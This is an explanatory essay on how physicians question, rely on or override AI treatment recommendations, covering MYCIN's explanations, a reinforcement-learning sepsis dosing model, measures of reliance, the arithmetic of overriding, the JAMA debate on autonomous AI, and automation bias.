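# How physicians can question, learn from and reject AI treatment recommendations

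## Machines that recommend treatments

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient when a decision is being made. Some of it only displays a guideline or plots a laboratory value. Some of it makes treatment recommendations, which are advice to give, withhold, change or dose a therapy. The physician may follow all, part or none of a recommendation, and has to notice when it is wrong. The difficulty of noticing errors depends largely on the software.

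### Four kinds of system

A rule-based alert uses medical knowledge that people have written down as conditions. For example, if the record lists a penicillin allergy and the physician orders a penicillin, a warning appears. The inputs are a few coded entries, such as allergies, age, kidney function and the new order. The physician sees a warning of a sentence or two, usually while ordering, and anyone can in principle look up the rule that triggered it.

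Models that predict benefit or harm take in similar entries and return a number, such as a patient's chance of serious bleeding on a blood thinner. Developers fit these models to the records of earlier patients instead of writing the rules by hand. To turn the number into a recommendation, somebody has to decide how much bleeding risk to accept in exchange for how much protection against a stroke. If the screen shows "treat" or "do not treat", the designers have already made that decision by choosing a threshold.

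Reinforcement-learning systems take in a running series of measurements and propose an action, such as a dose, which they update as the patient's condition changes. In the simplest designs, the physician sees only the dose.

A physician using a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and responds in ordinary language, types or pastes in a description of the case and gets a written answer. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) write in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* that such models can suggest treatment options, summarize medical knowledge and list possible diagnoses. They also cite evaluations in which the output changed with the wording of the prompt and with the amount and order of the information in it, so two physicians who describe the same patient differently may get different advice. The 12 clinicians they watched work through complex written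 cases mostly used the LLM to look things up or to confirm an idea, and these clinicians scanned the output for a single confirming cue before moving on.

It is easier to establish how many clinicians use AI at all in 2026 than how many consult it about treatment. HealthDay (2026) reported a survey of 1,007 clinicians by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America. In the survey, 89% had used AI for work in the past year and 20% had received any formal training in it. Among primary care doctors, 78% used AI to gather information about medications and 53% had used it to review test results or images. The 78% figure does not separate looking up a drug's interactions from asking which drug to give, so it is probably best taken as an upper estimate of how many of these doctors ask AI for drug recommendations.

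### MYCIN and the demand for reasons

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a treatment program that physicians could question. It recommended antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. It used rules from specialists. One rule was roughly that if the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*. The physician typed in answers to questions, and the program applied the rules relevant to its current goal.

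*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample consultation in which question 15 asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. A physician who typed WHY at this point saw the rule that needed the answer. The organism was already known to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen; if the infection had started outside hospital, these facts pointed, again at 0.8, to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. Typing WHY again showed that the program needed the family for a rule that identified the organism itself. HOW worked in the other direction, from a conclusion to its grounds. It showed that the organism's oxygen needs had been inferred by another rule, and that the physician had entered the Gram stain result herself at question 11.

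The program could explain its advice because it recorded every goal it had pursued, every rule it had tried and the clause at which a rule had failed. It translated the steps that had produced the advice into English, so a physician who disagreed could find the step or fact at fault.

The feature began as a programmers' debugging command that displayed the current rule in computer code, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's own account. The team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Randall Davis, who joined the project later, turned the command into WHY and added HOW. The team also acknowledged that the program could display a rule but could not explain why it was true, because it had no knowledge of the mechanism linking the rule's conditions to its conclusion. The rule might be enough to remind a specialist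 who already knew the medicine, but a student needed more explanation.

Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a consultation program from −2 to +2 in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey first published in 1981. The physicians rated the ability to explain its decisions about diagnosis and treatment highest, at 1.42. They rated never making an error in treatment planning near the bottom, at −0.25, and becoming the standard for acceptable practice lowest, at −0.80. They seem to have wanted something like a human consultant, whom they could question and who might sometimes be wrong.

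The sample was local, and 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing. Nearly half had no experience with computers. Their ratings are good evidence of what physicians expected to find useful, but much weaker evidence that explanations would improve their prescribing. MYCIN never went into clinical use, so it could not show whether they did.

### From patient record to suggested dose

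Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It has no rules written by a specialist. Sepsis is an infection that has led to life-threatening organ failure. Intensive-care physicians treat the failing circulation with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they differ widely over how much of each to give. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues wrote in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) that there is no universally agreed treatment and that individual patients respond very differently.

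In reinforcement learning, a program learns which action to take in each situation from the rewards and penalties that follow. A chess program can learn by playing millions of games. A program cannot be allowed to experiment with doses on patients this way, so the AI Clinician learned from records of the doses physicians had given and which patients survived.

The records covered 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The developers trained 500 candidate models, each on a different 80% sample of the admissions, and used the rest to pick the best model. The system recommends a treatment for a new patient in four steps.

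1. The software collects 48 variables from the record, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and the treatment so far. It condenses each four-hour block to one value per variable: heart rates become an average, urine volumes a sum. Where a measurement is missing, the last one stands in for a limited time.
2. It compares this profile with 750 typical profiles, or states, which a clustering algorithm derived from the training patients, and assigns the patient to the nearest.
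3. It looks up the possible actions for that state. There are at most 25, five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor, with "none" as the lowest level of each. The middle level of fluid, for example, is 50 to 180 millilitres over four hours.
4. It picks the action with the highest value and converts each level into a single figure, the median dose within that level.

The third and fourth steps rest on a quantity that the developers write as Q(s, a): the total reward to expect if a patient in state s receives action a and the program's own choices from then on. Survival to 90 days earns +100 and death −100. The recommended action is

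π*(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a),

which means the action a for which Q is largest in state s. To find these values, the developers counted how often training patients who received a given action in a given state moved to each other state in the next four hours, and worked back from the final survivals and deaths. Each step into the future reduces a reward by 1%, so a death 72 hours ahead, or 18 steps, still weighs about 83 of its 100 points. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times and limited the program to actions that physicians had taken fairly often. The AI Clinician therefore recombines familiar doses and does not invent new ones. On average it called for less fluid than physicians had given and for more vasopressor.

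Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed this advice to intensive-care doctors in an experiment. In its plain form, the advice was two doses written as text, beside tables and a graph of the patient's data, with no range or measure of confidence. The doses alone don't show that every patient in the same state gets the same pair, or that nothing outside the 48 variables can change them. Those variables don't include an ultrasound scan of the heart, which might well change a physician's mind about fluid.

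### Why treatment advice is hard to check

Scoring a decision as right or wrong requires a ground truth, which is an answer established independently. Diagnosis often has one. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter by MYCIN's developers, describes a new blood test for liver disease, which researchers can check against biopsies from the same patients. There is no comparable way to check which dose of a treatment was best.

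One difficulty is that each patient receives only one course of treatment. A man who received a litre of fluid and died might have lived on half a litre, or might have died anyway. The effect of the choice is the difference between two outcomes, and one of them never happened. Records of other patients help only if those patients were alike in everything that affected the outcome. When Komorowski and his co-authors tested the AI Clinician on a second database, of 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive-care units, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses had matched its advice, and it rose as the doses diverged from that advice. Good advice could explain this pattern, but so could physicians departing from the usual doses mainly in patients who were already deteriorating, for reasons that the 48 variables do not capture.

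The developers' main estimate has the same weakness. They could not observe patients under the program's policy, so they reweighted patients whom physicians had treated. The weight of each patient depends on the product, over all four-hour steps, of

π₁(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ),

where π₁ is the program's probability of choosing the dose that the patient in fact received and π₀ is the physicians' probability of choosing it. A patient whose physicians happened to do what the program would have done counts heavily. One whose physicians departed from it several times counts for almost nothing. On a scale from −100 to +100 the program's policy came out at a median of 84.5 and the physicians' at 56.9. The gap is large, but it leans on the patients whose care happened to match, and any hidden difference between them and the rest goes straight into the result. Komorowski and colleagues themselves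 called for trials with real-time data before anyone relied on the system.

Unlike a diagnosis of tuberculosis, which is right or wrong, a dose can be off by a little or a lot, so someone has to decide how close a physician's dose must be to the recommended one to count as a match. The AI Clinician's developers counted a vasopressor dose as matching when it was within 0.02 micrograms per kilogram per minute of the recommendation or within 10%, whichever was smaller. By that measure, physicians and the program agreed 58% of the time. A wider margin would have given a higher figure, and the data don't determine how wide the margin should be.

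Good physicians sometimes choose different treatments for the same case. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues had eight outside specialists grade prescriptions for ten difficult cases of meningitis, without telling them that one of the prescribers was a computer. The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five Stanford faculty members in infectious diseases averaged 55.5%, and the best of them reached 62.5%. In one case, four of the graders would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug with it and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. Yu, Fagan and colleagues acknowledge that more routine cases would probably have produced more agreement. Because the scores measure how often one expert accepts another's choice, MYCIN's 65% does not mean that 35% of its advice was wrong.

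In a harder test, Yu and colleagues also checked whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found. Both MYCIN and the physicians who had treated the patients passed in all ten cases. But the physicians had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough. A prescriber can pass this test by overprescribing, which exposes patients to side effects and further infections.

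The best treatment also depends on what the patient wants from it. The AI Clinician's reward is based only on survival. Its developers excluded patients whose treatment appeared to have been withdrawn, reasoning that decisions about them no longer aimed at survival and would have distorted the program's training. This was sensible, but it left the program with no examples of care that had a different aim. For a patient who would accept a somewhat higher risk of death to avoid months on a ventilator, the dose with the highest value in the table may be the wrong one.

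## When accepting or rejecting a recommendation is right

One patient's outcome cannot show whether a treatment was the best choice, so it is a poor guide to whether the physician was right to follow or reject a recommendation. A fairer test is whether the advice was sound given the evidence available at the time, and whether she followed it.

### Reliance, trust and agreement

Those two questions together give four possibilities.

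| | Physician follows the advice | Physician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is sound | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is unsound | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance (a justified rejection) |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and not following it when it is worse. A study has to report both over-reliance and under-reliance to show how well a physician uses a system, because a physician can avoid under-reliance by accepting every recommendation and over-reliance by ignoring them all.

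The definition compares the advice with the physician's own judgement, while the table is based only on whether the advice is sound, so the same decision can be right by the definition and wrong by the table. Suppose a system recommends twice the right dose when the physician was about to give five times the right dose. The advice is unsound, but following it does less harm than ignoring it. She would do better still to doubt both figures and ring a pharmacist. Amendments also complicate the count, because a physician who accepts the recommended drug but halves the dose has made two decisions, and each needs its own place in the table.

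Trust is an attitude, roughly a willingness to depend on the system, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people. Reliance is behaviour, and it can occur without much trust. A doctor who has little trust in a dosing program may still accept its figure because she has no time to work out her own. Trust can also match a system's record and still lead to mistakes. A doctor who correctly believes that a program is right nine times in ten, and so always follows it, over-relies on it in the one case in ten when it is wrong.

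A physician may agree with an AI recommendation by coincidence. Intensive-care doctors' vasopressor doses matched the AI Clinician's 58% of the time, but the doctors had never seen its advice, because its developers made the comparison afterwards from records. To show that a physician relied on a recommendation, a researcher needs to know what the physician would have done without it.

### Measuring a change of dose

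In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) asked nineteen intensive-care physicians to choose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. Each physician examined a mannequin in a hospital's simulation suite and read its charts. An experimenter playing a nurse then asked how much fluid and how much noradrenaline, a vasopressor, to give over the next hour. After the physician answered, a screen showed a recommendation that the researchers had invented, safe in some scenarios and unsafe in others. The physician then confirmed or changed the doses.

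To measure the advice's influence, the researchers used a formula that they credit to Yaniv, usually called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a physician first orders noradrenaline at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the system recommends 0.20, and she settles on 0.16. She has moved 0.06 of the 0.10 between her first order and the recommendation, so the weight is 0.6. The weight would have been 0 if she had stayed at 0.10 and 1 if she had adopted the recommendation. If she had moved away from the advice, to 0.08, it would have been −0.2.

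When the physician's first dose equals the recommended one, the denominator of the weight of advice is zero and the weight is undefined. Such a case contains no information about her reliance on the system, so an average weight of advice describes only cases in which the two doses differ. A small difference can inflate the weight. A physician who starts at 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.11 and ends at 0.13 has a weight of 3, though all three doses are close.

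A simpler measure, the distance between the final dose and the recommended dose, can mislead because it depends on where each doctor started. In the simulation, the final fluid orders were on average 171 millilitres per hour from the safe recommendations and 155 from the unsafe ones, which makes the doctors appear to have followed dangerous advice at least as closely as good advice. However, their orders were already an average of 217 millilitres per hour from the group's mean before they saw any recommendation. For noradrenaline, the distances were 0.04 with safe advice and 0.30 with unsafe advice. This suggests that the doctors held back from the dangerous doses, although the unsafe recommendations may simply have been further from anything they would have ordered.

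The weight of advice accounts for the physician's starting point, but it does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. A weight of 0.6 is mostly appropriate reliance if the recommended dose was sound and serious over-reliance if it was not, so researchers have to report the weight separately for sound and unsound advice, as Nagendran and colleagues did. The measure also works only for quantities such as doses, and not for a choice between two antibiotics.

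### When overriding improves on the system

Over many cases, a physician who overrides some of an AI system's recommendations can get better or worse results than the system would alone. An invented example shows what this depends on. A physician and an AI system each answer the same 1,000 cases, and someone later determines which answers were right.

| | Physician right | Physician wrong | Total |
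|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 740 | 160 | 900 |
| AI wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The physician is right in 800 of the 1,000 cases on her own, and in 900 if she always follows the AI. If she sometimes overrides it and keeps her own answer, this makes no difference in the 740 cases that both get right. It also makes no difference in the 40 that both get wrong, unless the disagreement leads her to a third and better answer. The choice between her answer and the AI's matters only in the other 220 cases, where only one of them is right.

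Let g be the share of the 60 cases in which she overrides the AI and is right to, and b the share of the 160 in which she overrides it and is wrong to. Her number of right decisions is

740 + 60g + 160(1 − b) = 900 + 60g − 160b.

A physician who overrides the AI in 70% of 60 cases where it is wrong and 20% of 160 cases where it is right corrects 42 bad recommendations but rejects 32 good ones. As a result, 910 patients get the right treatment, ten more than with the AI alone. If she overrides it in 30% of the 160 cases instead, she rejects 48 good recommendations and the total falls to 894, six fewer than with the AI alone.

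She beats the AI only if 60g is greater than 160b, which means that

g / b > 160 / 60, or about 2.7.

For her overrides to gain at least as many right decisions as they lose, a physician has to be about 2.7 times as likely to override when the AI is wrong and she is right as when the AI is right and she is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately seeking or weighing evidence against it, would make her less likely to override when the AI is wrong and she is right. A physician who overrides at random is equally likely to override in both cases, and loses ten right decisions for every ten percentage points of overriding.

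The physician who scores 894 with the AI does slightly worse than the AI alone, but much better than the 800 she scores on her own. Much of the argument over human oversight arises because some people compare her result with the AI's and others compare it with her unaided score.

A more accurate AI raises the ratio the physician needs, by an amount that depends on which errors it stops making. Suppose that it now gets 940 cases right and the physician still gets 800. If the 40 new successes are all cases that both used to get wrong, only the AI is right in 200 cases and only the physician in 60, so she needs a ratio of 200/60, or 3.3. The physician with rates of 70% and 20% still makes two more right decisions than she would by accepting every recommendation. If the 40 are all cases that only she used to get right, only the AI is right in 160 cases and only the physician in 20. The ratio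 she needs becomes 160/20, or 8, and with the same rates she makes 18 fewer right decisions than she would by accepting every recommendation.

We therefore cannot tell from published accuracy figures whether overriding helps. In the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites a 2026 test of MIRA, an autonomous system, on 311 simulated records. Its diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, against 78.1% for physicians. With those totals, only the AI could have been right in 12% of cases and only the physicians in 2.3%, and overriding would then need a ratio above 5. But the shares could also have been 20% and 10.3%, and then a ratio of 2 would be enough. To show whether physicians should override, researchers need to publish how often both were right, only the AI was right, only the physicians were right, and neither was right.

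The calculation also weights every mistake equally. If following an unsound recommendation does twice as much harm, on average, as rejecting a sound one, each unsound recommendation rejected counts double, and the ratio needed in the original example falls to 160/120, or about 1.3. A physician has good reason to be quicker to reject a dose that could kill than one that might only be less effective.

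### The argument for deference

Most physicians do not know their own g and b. If the system is right more often than they are, it is tempting to conclude that they should simply do what it recommends. The argument might run as follows:

1. Across patients of this kind, the system chooses the right treatment more often than the physician does.
2. Nothing marks this patient as one for whom the system does worse than usual.
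3. The physician has no relevant information that the system lacks.
4. Where the system errs, the physician mostly errs too, so her own judgement would rescue few patients.
5. The standard of "right" used to score the system is also the right standard for this patient.
6. Therefore, when the two disagree, the physician should follow the system.

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority if it is better placed than you are to judge a question, but they disagree about how to treat one. Some think the authority's judgement should replace your own reasons, because weighing the two together reintroduces your mistakes. Others think it is strong evidence to add to what you already have. The invented example partly supports both views, because weighing produced 910 right decisions for one physician and 894 for another, while replacing their judgement with the AI's would give each of them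 900.

A physician can usually ask a human authority for her reasons, and a colleague who disagrees may change her mind after hearing the physician's. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, writes that users of an opaque system do not know how it produced its output, so they can only decide whether to rely on it. This makes it harder for a physician to weigh the system's recommendation against her own view. But an opaque system may still be right more often than she is, so its opacity alone does not show that she should trust her own view.

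An accuracy of 90% is an average over everyone tested, so the AI may be less accurate for some kinds of patient. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients were on dialysis, and that the AI was right for 60 of them and the physician for 75. Among the other 900, the AI was right for 840 and the physician for 725. The totals are still 900 and 800, but the physician has the better record for dialysis patients. To reject a recommendation because the patient is unusual, she needs evidence like this, or at least a definite reason to expect that she would do better than the AI, such as knowing that the developers left dialysis patients out of the training data. Almost every patient is unusual in some way, and a physician who treats each peculiarity as an exception will soon be overriding good advice.

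A physician has a better reason to depart from a recommendation when she has information that the system lacks, such as the heart scan missing from the AI Clinician's inputs. Nagendran and colleagues note that even their simulation left out examining a patient repeatedly, watching how the patient changes over time, and talking to colleagues. The extra information has to be new to the system and has to change the treatment. If a patient looks frail and the program already has the age, weight and blood results that go with frailty, lowering the dose again for frailty counts it twice.

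Whether physicians make the same errors as an AI system depends on the system. In the invented example, if the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 20 cases, and the break-even ratio would have been 180/80, or 2.25. With 40 such cases the ratio is 2.7, because the more errors they share, the fewer the physician can correct. Shared errors may well be common where a program learned from doctors' past prescriptions and reproduces their habits.

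Hildt describes a case of shared errors, although it concerns recognising an emergency rather than treating one. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, a program analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. According to Hildt, the dispatchers missed the same patients as the program and others too, so they could hardly have caught an arrest that it had missed. Yet dispatchers who received alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who worked alone. They seem to have disregarded many of the alerts, which looks like under-reliance. But full deference would also have had a drawback, because in an earlier study of recorded calls, a smaller share of the program's alarms than of the dispatchers' had been correct. Each false alarm can send an ambulance away from someone who needs it.

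The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study in which people and AI systems made systematically different errors, so each could make up for the other's failures. Groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most accurate answers. The study used written diagnostic cases, though, and one physician using one dosing program has fewer independent opinions to draw on.

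A system that aims only at survival is wrong for a patient who wants something else, however accurate it becomes. Gupta makes the related point in the Hindustan Times that automating diagnosis cannot settle whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or wanted. The physician therefore should not defer to the system about the goal of treatment. But this doesn't mean she should choose the goal herself, since she may misjudge what the patient wants, and the obvious remedy is to ask.

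Once the aim of treatment is clear, it may be reasonable for physicians to defer to an AI about how to achieve it. Gupta cites UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system calculates doses within them or directs the patient to seek help.

A physician with no specific reason to reject a recommendation will probably do better by following it if the system has a better record than the physician with similar patients, its inputs include the relevant facts, and it is designed to serve the patient's own goals. Someone can check each of these conditions. A vague feeling that the dose is wrong is evidence against the recommendation only if such feelings have tended to be right.

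### The dispute in *JAMA*

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla go beyond deference to AI in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article published in *JAMA* in August 2026. They argue that a physician's involvement may eventually make care worse. According to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), the four believe generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030.

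Their central claim, quoted in Medical Economics, is that keeping humans in place to correct AI errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". In terms of the invented example, they think physicians override too many sound recommendations for each unsound one they catch. They also expect the problem to grow. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes their view that AI is improving rapidly while physicians are at risk of deskilling, which means losing an ability by relying on a machine to exercise it. Both trends would raise the break-even ratio, since the AI would make fewer errors and physicians could correct fewer of the rest.

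Two of the four have business interests in the field. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online company that treats patients with AI, and Vinod Khosla founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures. That is a reason to examine their evidence closely, which has to be judged on its own merits.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler set out some of this evidence in a reply to Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco. Wachter (2026) published the reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. Zeltzer's study of 461 real patient visits is the closest to treatment decisions. An AI system questioned each patient in a structured online chat and generated treatment recommendations. Physicians then saw the patient and made their own recommendations, with access to the AI's. According to Emanuel and Baker-Butler, the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's.

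This is better evidence than a written test, because the patients were real and the AI had to gather the facts. But if many of the physicians had access to the AI's advice and never read it, the study compares doctors with the AI and provides little evidence about whether doctors make its advice worse when they try to correct it. A study of overriding would have to record what each physician thought first, whether she read the recommendation and what she then did.

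The two sides also disagree about how well an AI gathers facts. Wachter accepts that AI often does better than doctors when given well-chosen facts, and that "we doctors may sometimes get in the way if we try to intervene". But he doubts that patients know which facts to offer, and cites a 2026 Oxford study by Bean in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness. One of them described the worst headache of a patient's life as a bad headache, which a patient who really had it would presumably not have done.

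They point instead to AMIE, a conversational system from Google. Specialists rated its questioning about the main complaint favourably in 97% of cases, against 50% for physicians, and its questioning about medication in 68%, against 45%. The patients were actors, so the study does not show how AMIE would do with someone frightened or confused. Wachter has since said that he expects AI to master the task eventually. He still disagrees about the other things physicians do for patients, and how much patients will continue to value them.

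The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework on physicians' responsibilities in the same week. Under the framework, according to TechTarget, physicians are ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals, circumstances and preferences, and should balance competing risks. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Many people would not, but their reluctance doesn't show whether a physician improves the AI's decisions.

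Whyte's objections to the evidence are stronger. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, an Italian report on the dispute, gives three: many of the studies are simulations, many are not blinded, and not all of them support the claim. Blinding matters a great deal in studies of treatment, because a choice is often counted as right if an expert approves of it, and an expert who knows which plan came from the AI may rate it higher or lower for that reason. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that his prediction was about the next four years. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but he thereby concedes that present studies do not establish the conclusion.

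Better treatment decisions also need to improve patients' outcomes. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji urges caution, citing medicine's long experience with quality improvement, a field that assesses care by structure, process and outcome. Choosing the recommended drug is part of process. In a 2026 Kenyan trial that Gupta mentions in the Hindustan Times, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

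The AMA has not ruled out giving machines more authority. In *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, Kallur summarises a separate AMA document on AI that performs clinical functions. Under that document, such authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", and oversight can change as the evidence does. On this point, the AMA and its critics disagree mainly about how much has been proved.

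### Physicians and AI in 52 studies

In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), Liu and colleagues analysed data from 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. They found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the team rarely achieves full complementarity. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarises the analysis, explains full complementarity as the team doing better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

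The Hindustan Times article gives figures for an analysis of 52 studies, very likely the same one. Clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than those without it. Fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and some did worse. "Fewer than half" is a milder finding than "rarely", which matters when deciding whether a physician's check is worth having.

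Either version resembles the physician who scored 894, well above her own 800 and slightly below the AI's 900. This counts against the assumption that adding a human necessarily makes an AI safer. It also does not establish the *JAMA* claim, because a pooled average combines tasks on which the AI was stronger with tasks on which the clinician was. The abstract refers to clinicians reviewing diagnostic cases, so applying the result to treatment requires caution.

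Clinicians benefited more from the AI when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they committed to an answer first, and junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. Juniors may have benefited more because they make more mistakes on their own, which gives the AI more to correct. The result does not show that juniors are better at spotting the AI's mistakes. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch bad recommendations would need to test that ability separately.

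Studies of LLMs have had similar results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of clinicians working with these models. In studies that compared clinicians, the model and the two together, the combination did not always outperform the model alone, and the evidence was highly uncertain. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, accepts that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, but also argues that such tests isolate one part of clinical work.

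*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that most of the research covered diagnostic interpretation and less of it covered treatment decisions. Researchers usually measured performance on the immediate task and seldom measured what happened to patients. A hospital deciding how freely its physicians should override a dosing system would therefore have to collect its own data.

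## Automation bias

When an AI system is more accurate than a physician, her overrides improve on its advice only if she can tell the bad advice from the good. Automation bias, which is accepting the system's output without adequately looking for or weighing evidence against it, makes that unlikely. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Pilots in flight simulators shut down a healthy engine because of a false automated warning, and missed faults that the automation had not reported. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, refers to the long study of people and automation in a brief on AI. It warns that clinicians will not always review AI output effectively and consistently, even though human oversight of AI depends on such review.

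### Commission and omission

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. For example, a program recommends the full dose of an antibiotic that the kidneys clear, and the physician orders it even though the chart shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. In radiotherapy, a physician might accept a tumour outline that the program drew incorrectly.

An error of omission is failing to notice or do something because the system did not flag it. Suppose a program checks a new prescription against a patient's other drugs and shows no warning, because nobody has entered a herbal remedy the patient buys himself. Because there is no warning, the physician assumes the combination is safe and doesn't ask what else the patient takes. Researchers can find errors of commission by comparing orders with recommendations, but to find omissions they have to establish separately what the physician should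 have noticed.

An LLM's recommendations can also be incomplete. *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, a trade-press article from PPC Land, reports that 76.6% of the models' severely harmful errors were failures to recommend a critical test or treatment. A physician who treats a model's list as complete will make the same omissions.

Automation bias can enter a decision at several points. A physician who has checked fifty correct recommendations may not make the effort to check the next one. Another may look at a patient's kidney results but dismiss them as a laboratory error because the recommended dose looks definite. A third may assume that the pharmacist has already checked. With LLMs, fluent prose adds to the problem by making errors sound plausible, a danger that NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls the "fluency trap". These causes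 need different remedies. A reminder to open the kidney results would help a physician who hadn't looked at them, but not one who had looked and dismissed them.

A physician's opinion of AI may be a poor guide to how susceptible she is to automation bias. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians gave doses of an effective drug to patients, some of whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive. Most physicians gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. The researchers expected the effect to be stronger in physicians who thought the AI reliable or had a positive attitude to AI, but found no influence of either.

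### Errors that look the same

Justified trust can produce exactly the same mistake as automation bias. Suppose a physician is 70% sure that drug A is better for a patient than drug B, and a program that picks the better drug nine times in ten recommends B. If the program's errors are unrelated to hers, the probability that B is better is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%.

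The physician should switch from treatment A to B, as the AI recommends. If A turns out to have been better, she has made an error of commission, but not through automation bias, because she weighed the evidence properly. It would be automation bias if her patient's chart recorded an allergy to B and she either didn't check the chart or ignored the allergy. "Over-reliance" describes only the result, and automation bias is one possible cause.

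Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to the first figure seen, whatever the figure's source. A physician who sees "40 milligrams" before choosing a dose may choose one closer to 40 whether the figure came from an AI system, a colleague or a misprint. The weight of advice cannot separate anchoring from automation bias, because it measures how far a dose moved but not why. Researchers could separate them by showing the same wrong dose to different physicians and varying only its stated source. If physicians move as far towards the dose when it is attributed to a colleague as when it is attributed to an AI system, their error has little to do with automation.

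In confirmation bias, a physician seeks or favours evidence for a belief she already holds, whereas in automation bias the belief comes from the machine. The two can combine when she uses an LLM, because her input influences its answer. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) describes this influence. If a physician types that she suspects pneumonia, the LLM may repeat her suspicion in better wording, and she may count that as a second opinion. The clinicians described earlier, who scanned an LLM's output for a single confirming cue, may have been at risk of this.

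Ignorance is a separate reason for following bad advice. A physician who does not know that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy may weigh everything she knows and still follow a recommendation to prescribe it, and she might have prescribed it without any advice. Looking up the drug would prevent the mistake, but reading the chart more carefully would not.

### What a study has to show

Some physicians who agree with an AI system's wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake unaided, so even a high rate of agreement does not establish automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a study that addresses this problem with an unassisted condition. Physicians questioned simulated patients by voice, either with AI suggestions or without any diagnostic aid. The researchers expected that seeing the suggestions would improve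 physicians' accuracy but also make them more likely to submit the AI's wrong diagnoses. The unassisted condition provides a baseline for how often physicians would submit those diagnoses anyway.

The most informative experiment would randomise physicians to correct advice, wrong advice or no advice on the same cases. If their average scores are C, W and N respectively, then

C − W = (C − N) + (N − W).

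A study that compares only correct with wrong advice measures the benefit of correct advice plus the harm of wrong advice, so it can't show how large each one is. Suppose physicians score 85 with correct advice and 65 with wrong advice. If they score 67 with no advice, correct advice raises their score by 18 points and wrong advice lowers it by two. If they score 83 with no advice, the harm of wrong advice accounts for 18 of the 20 points.

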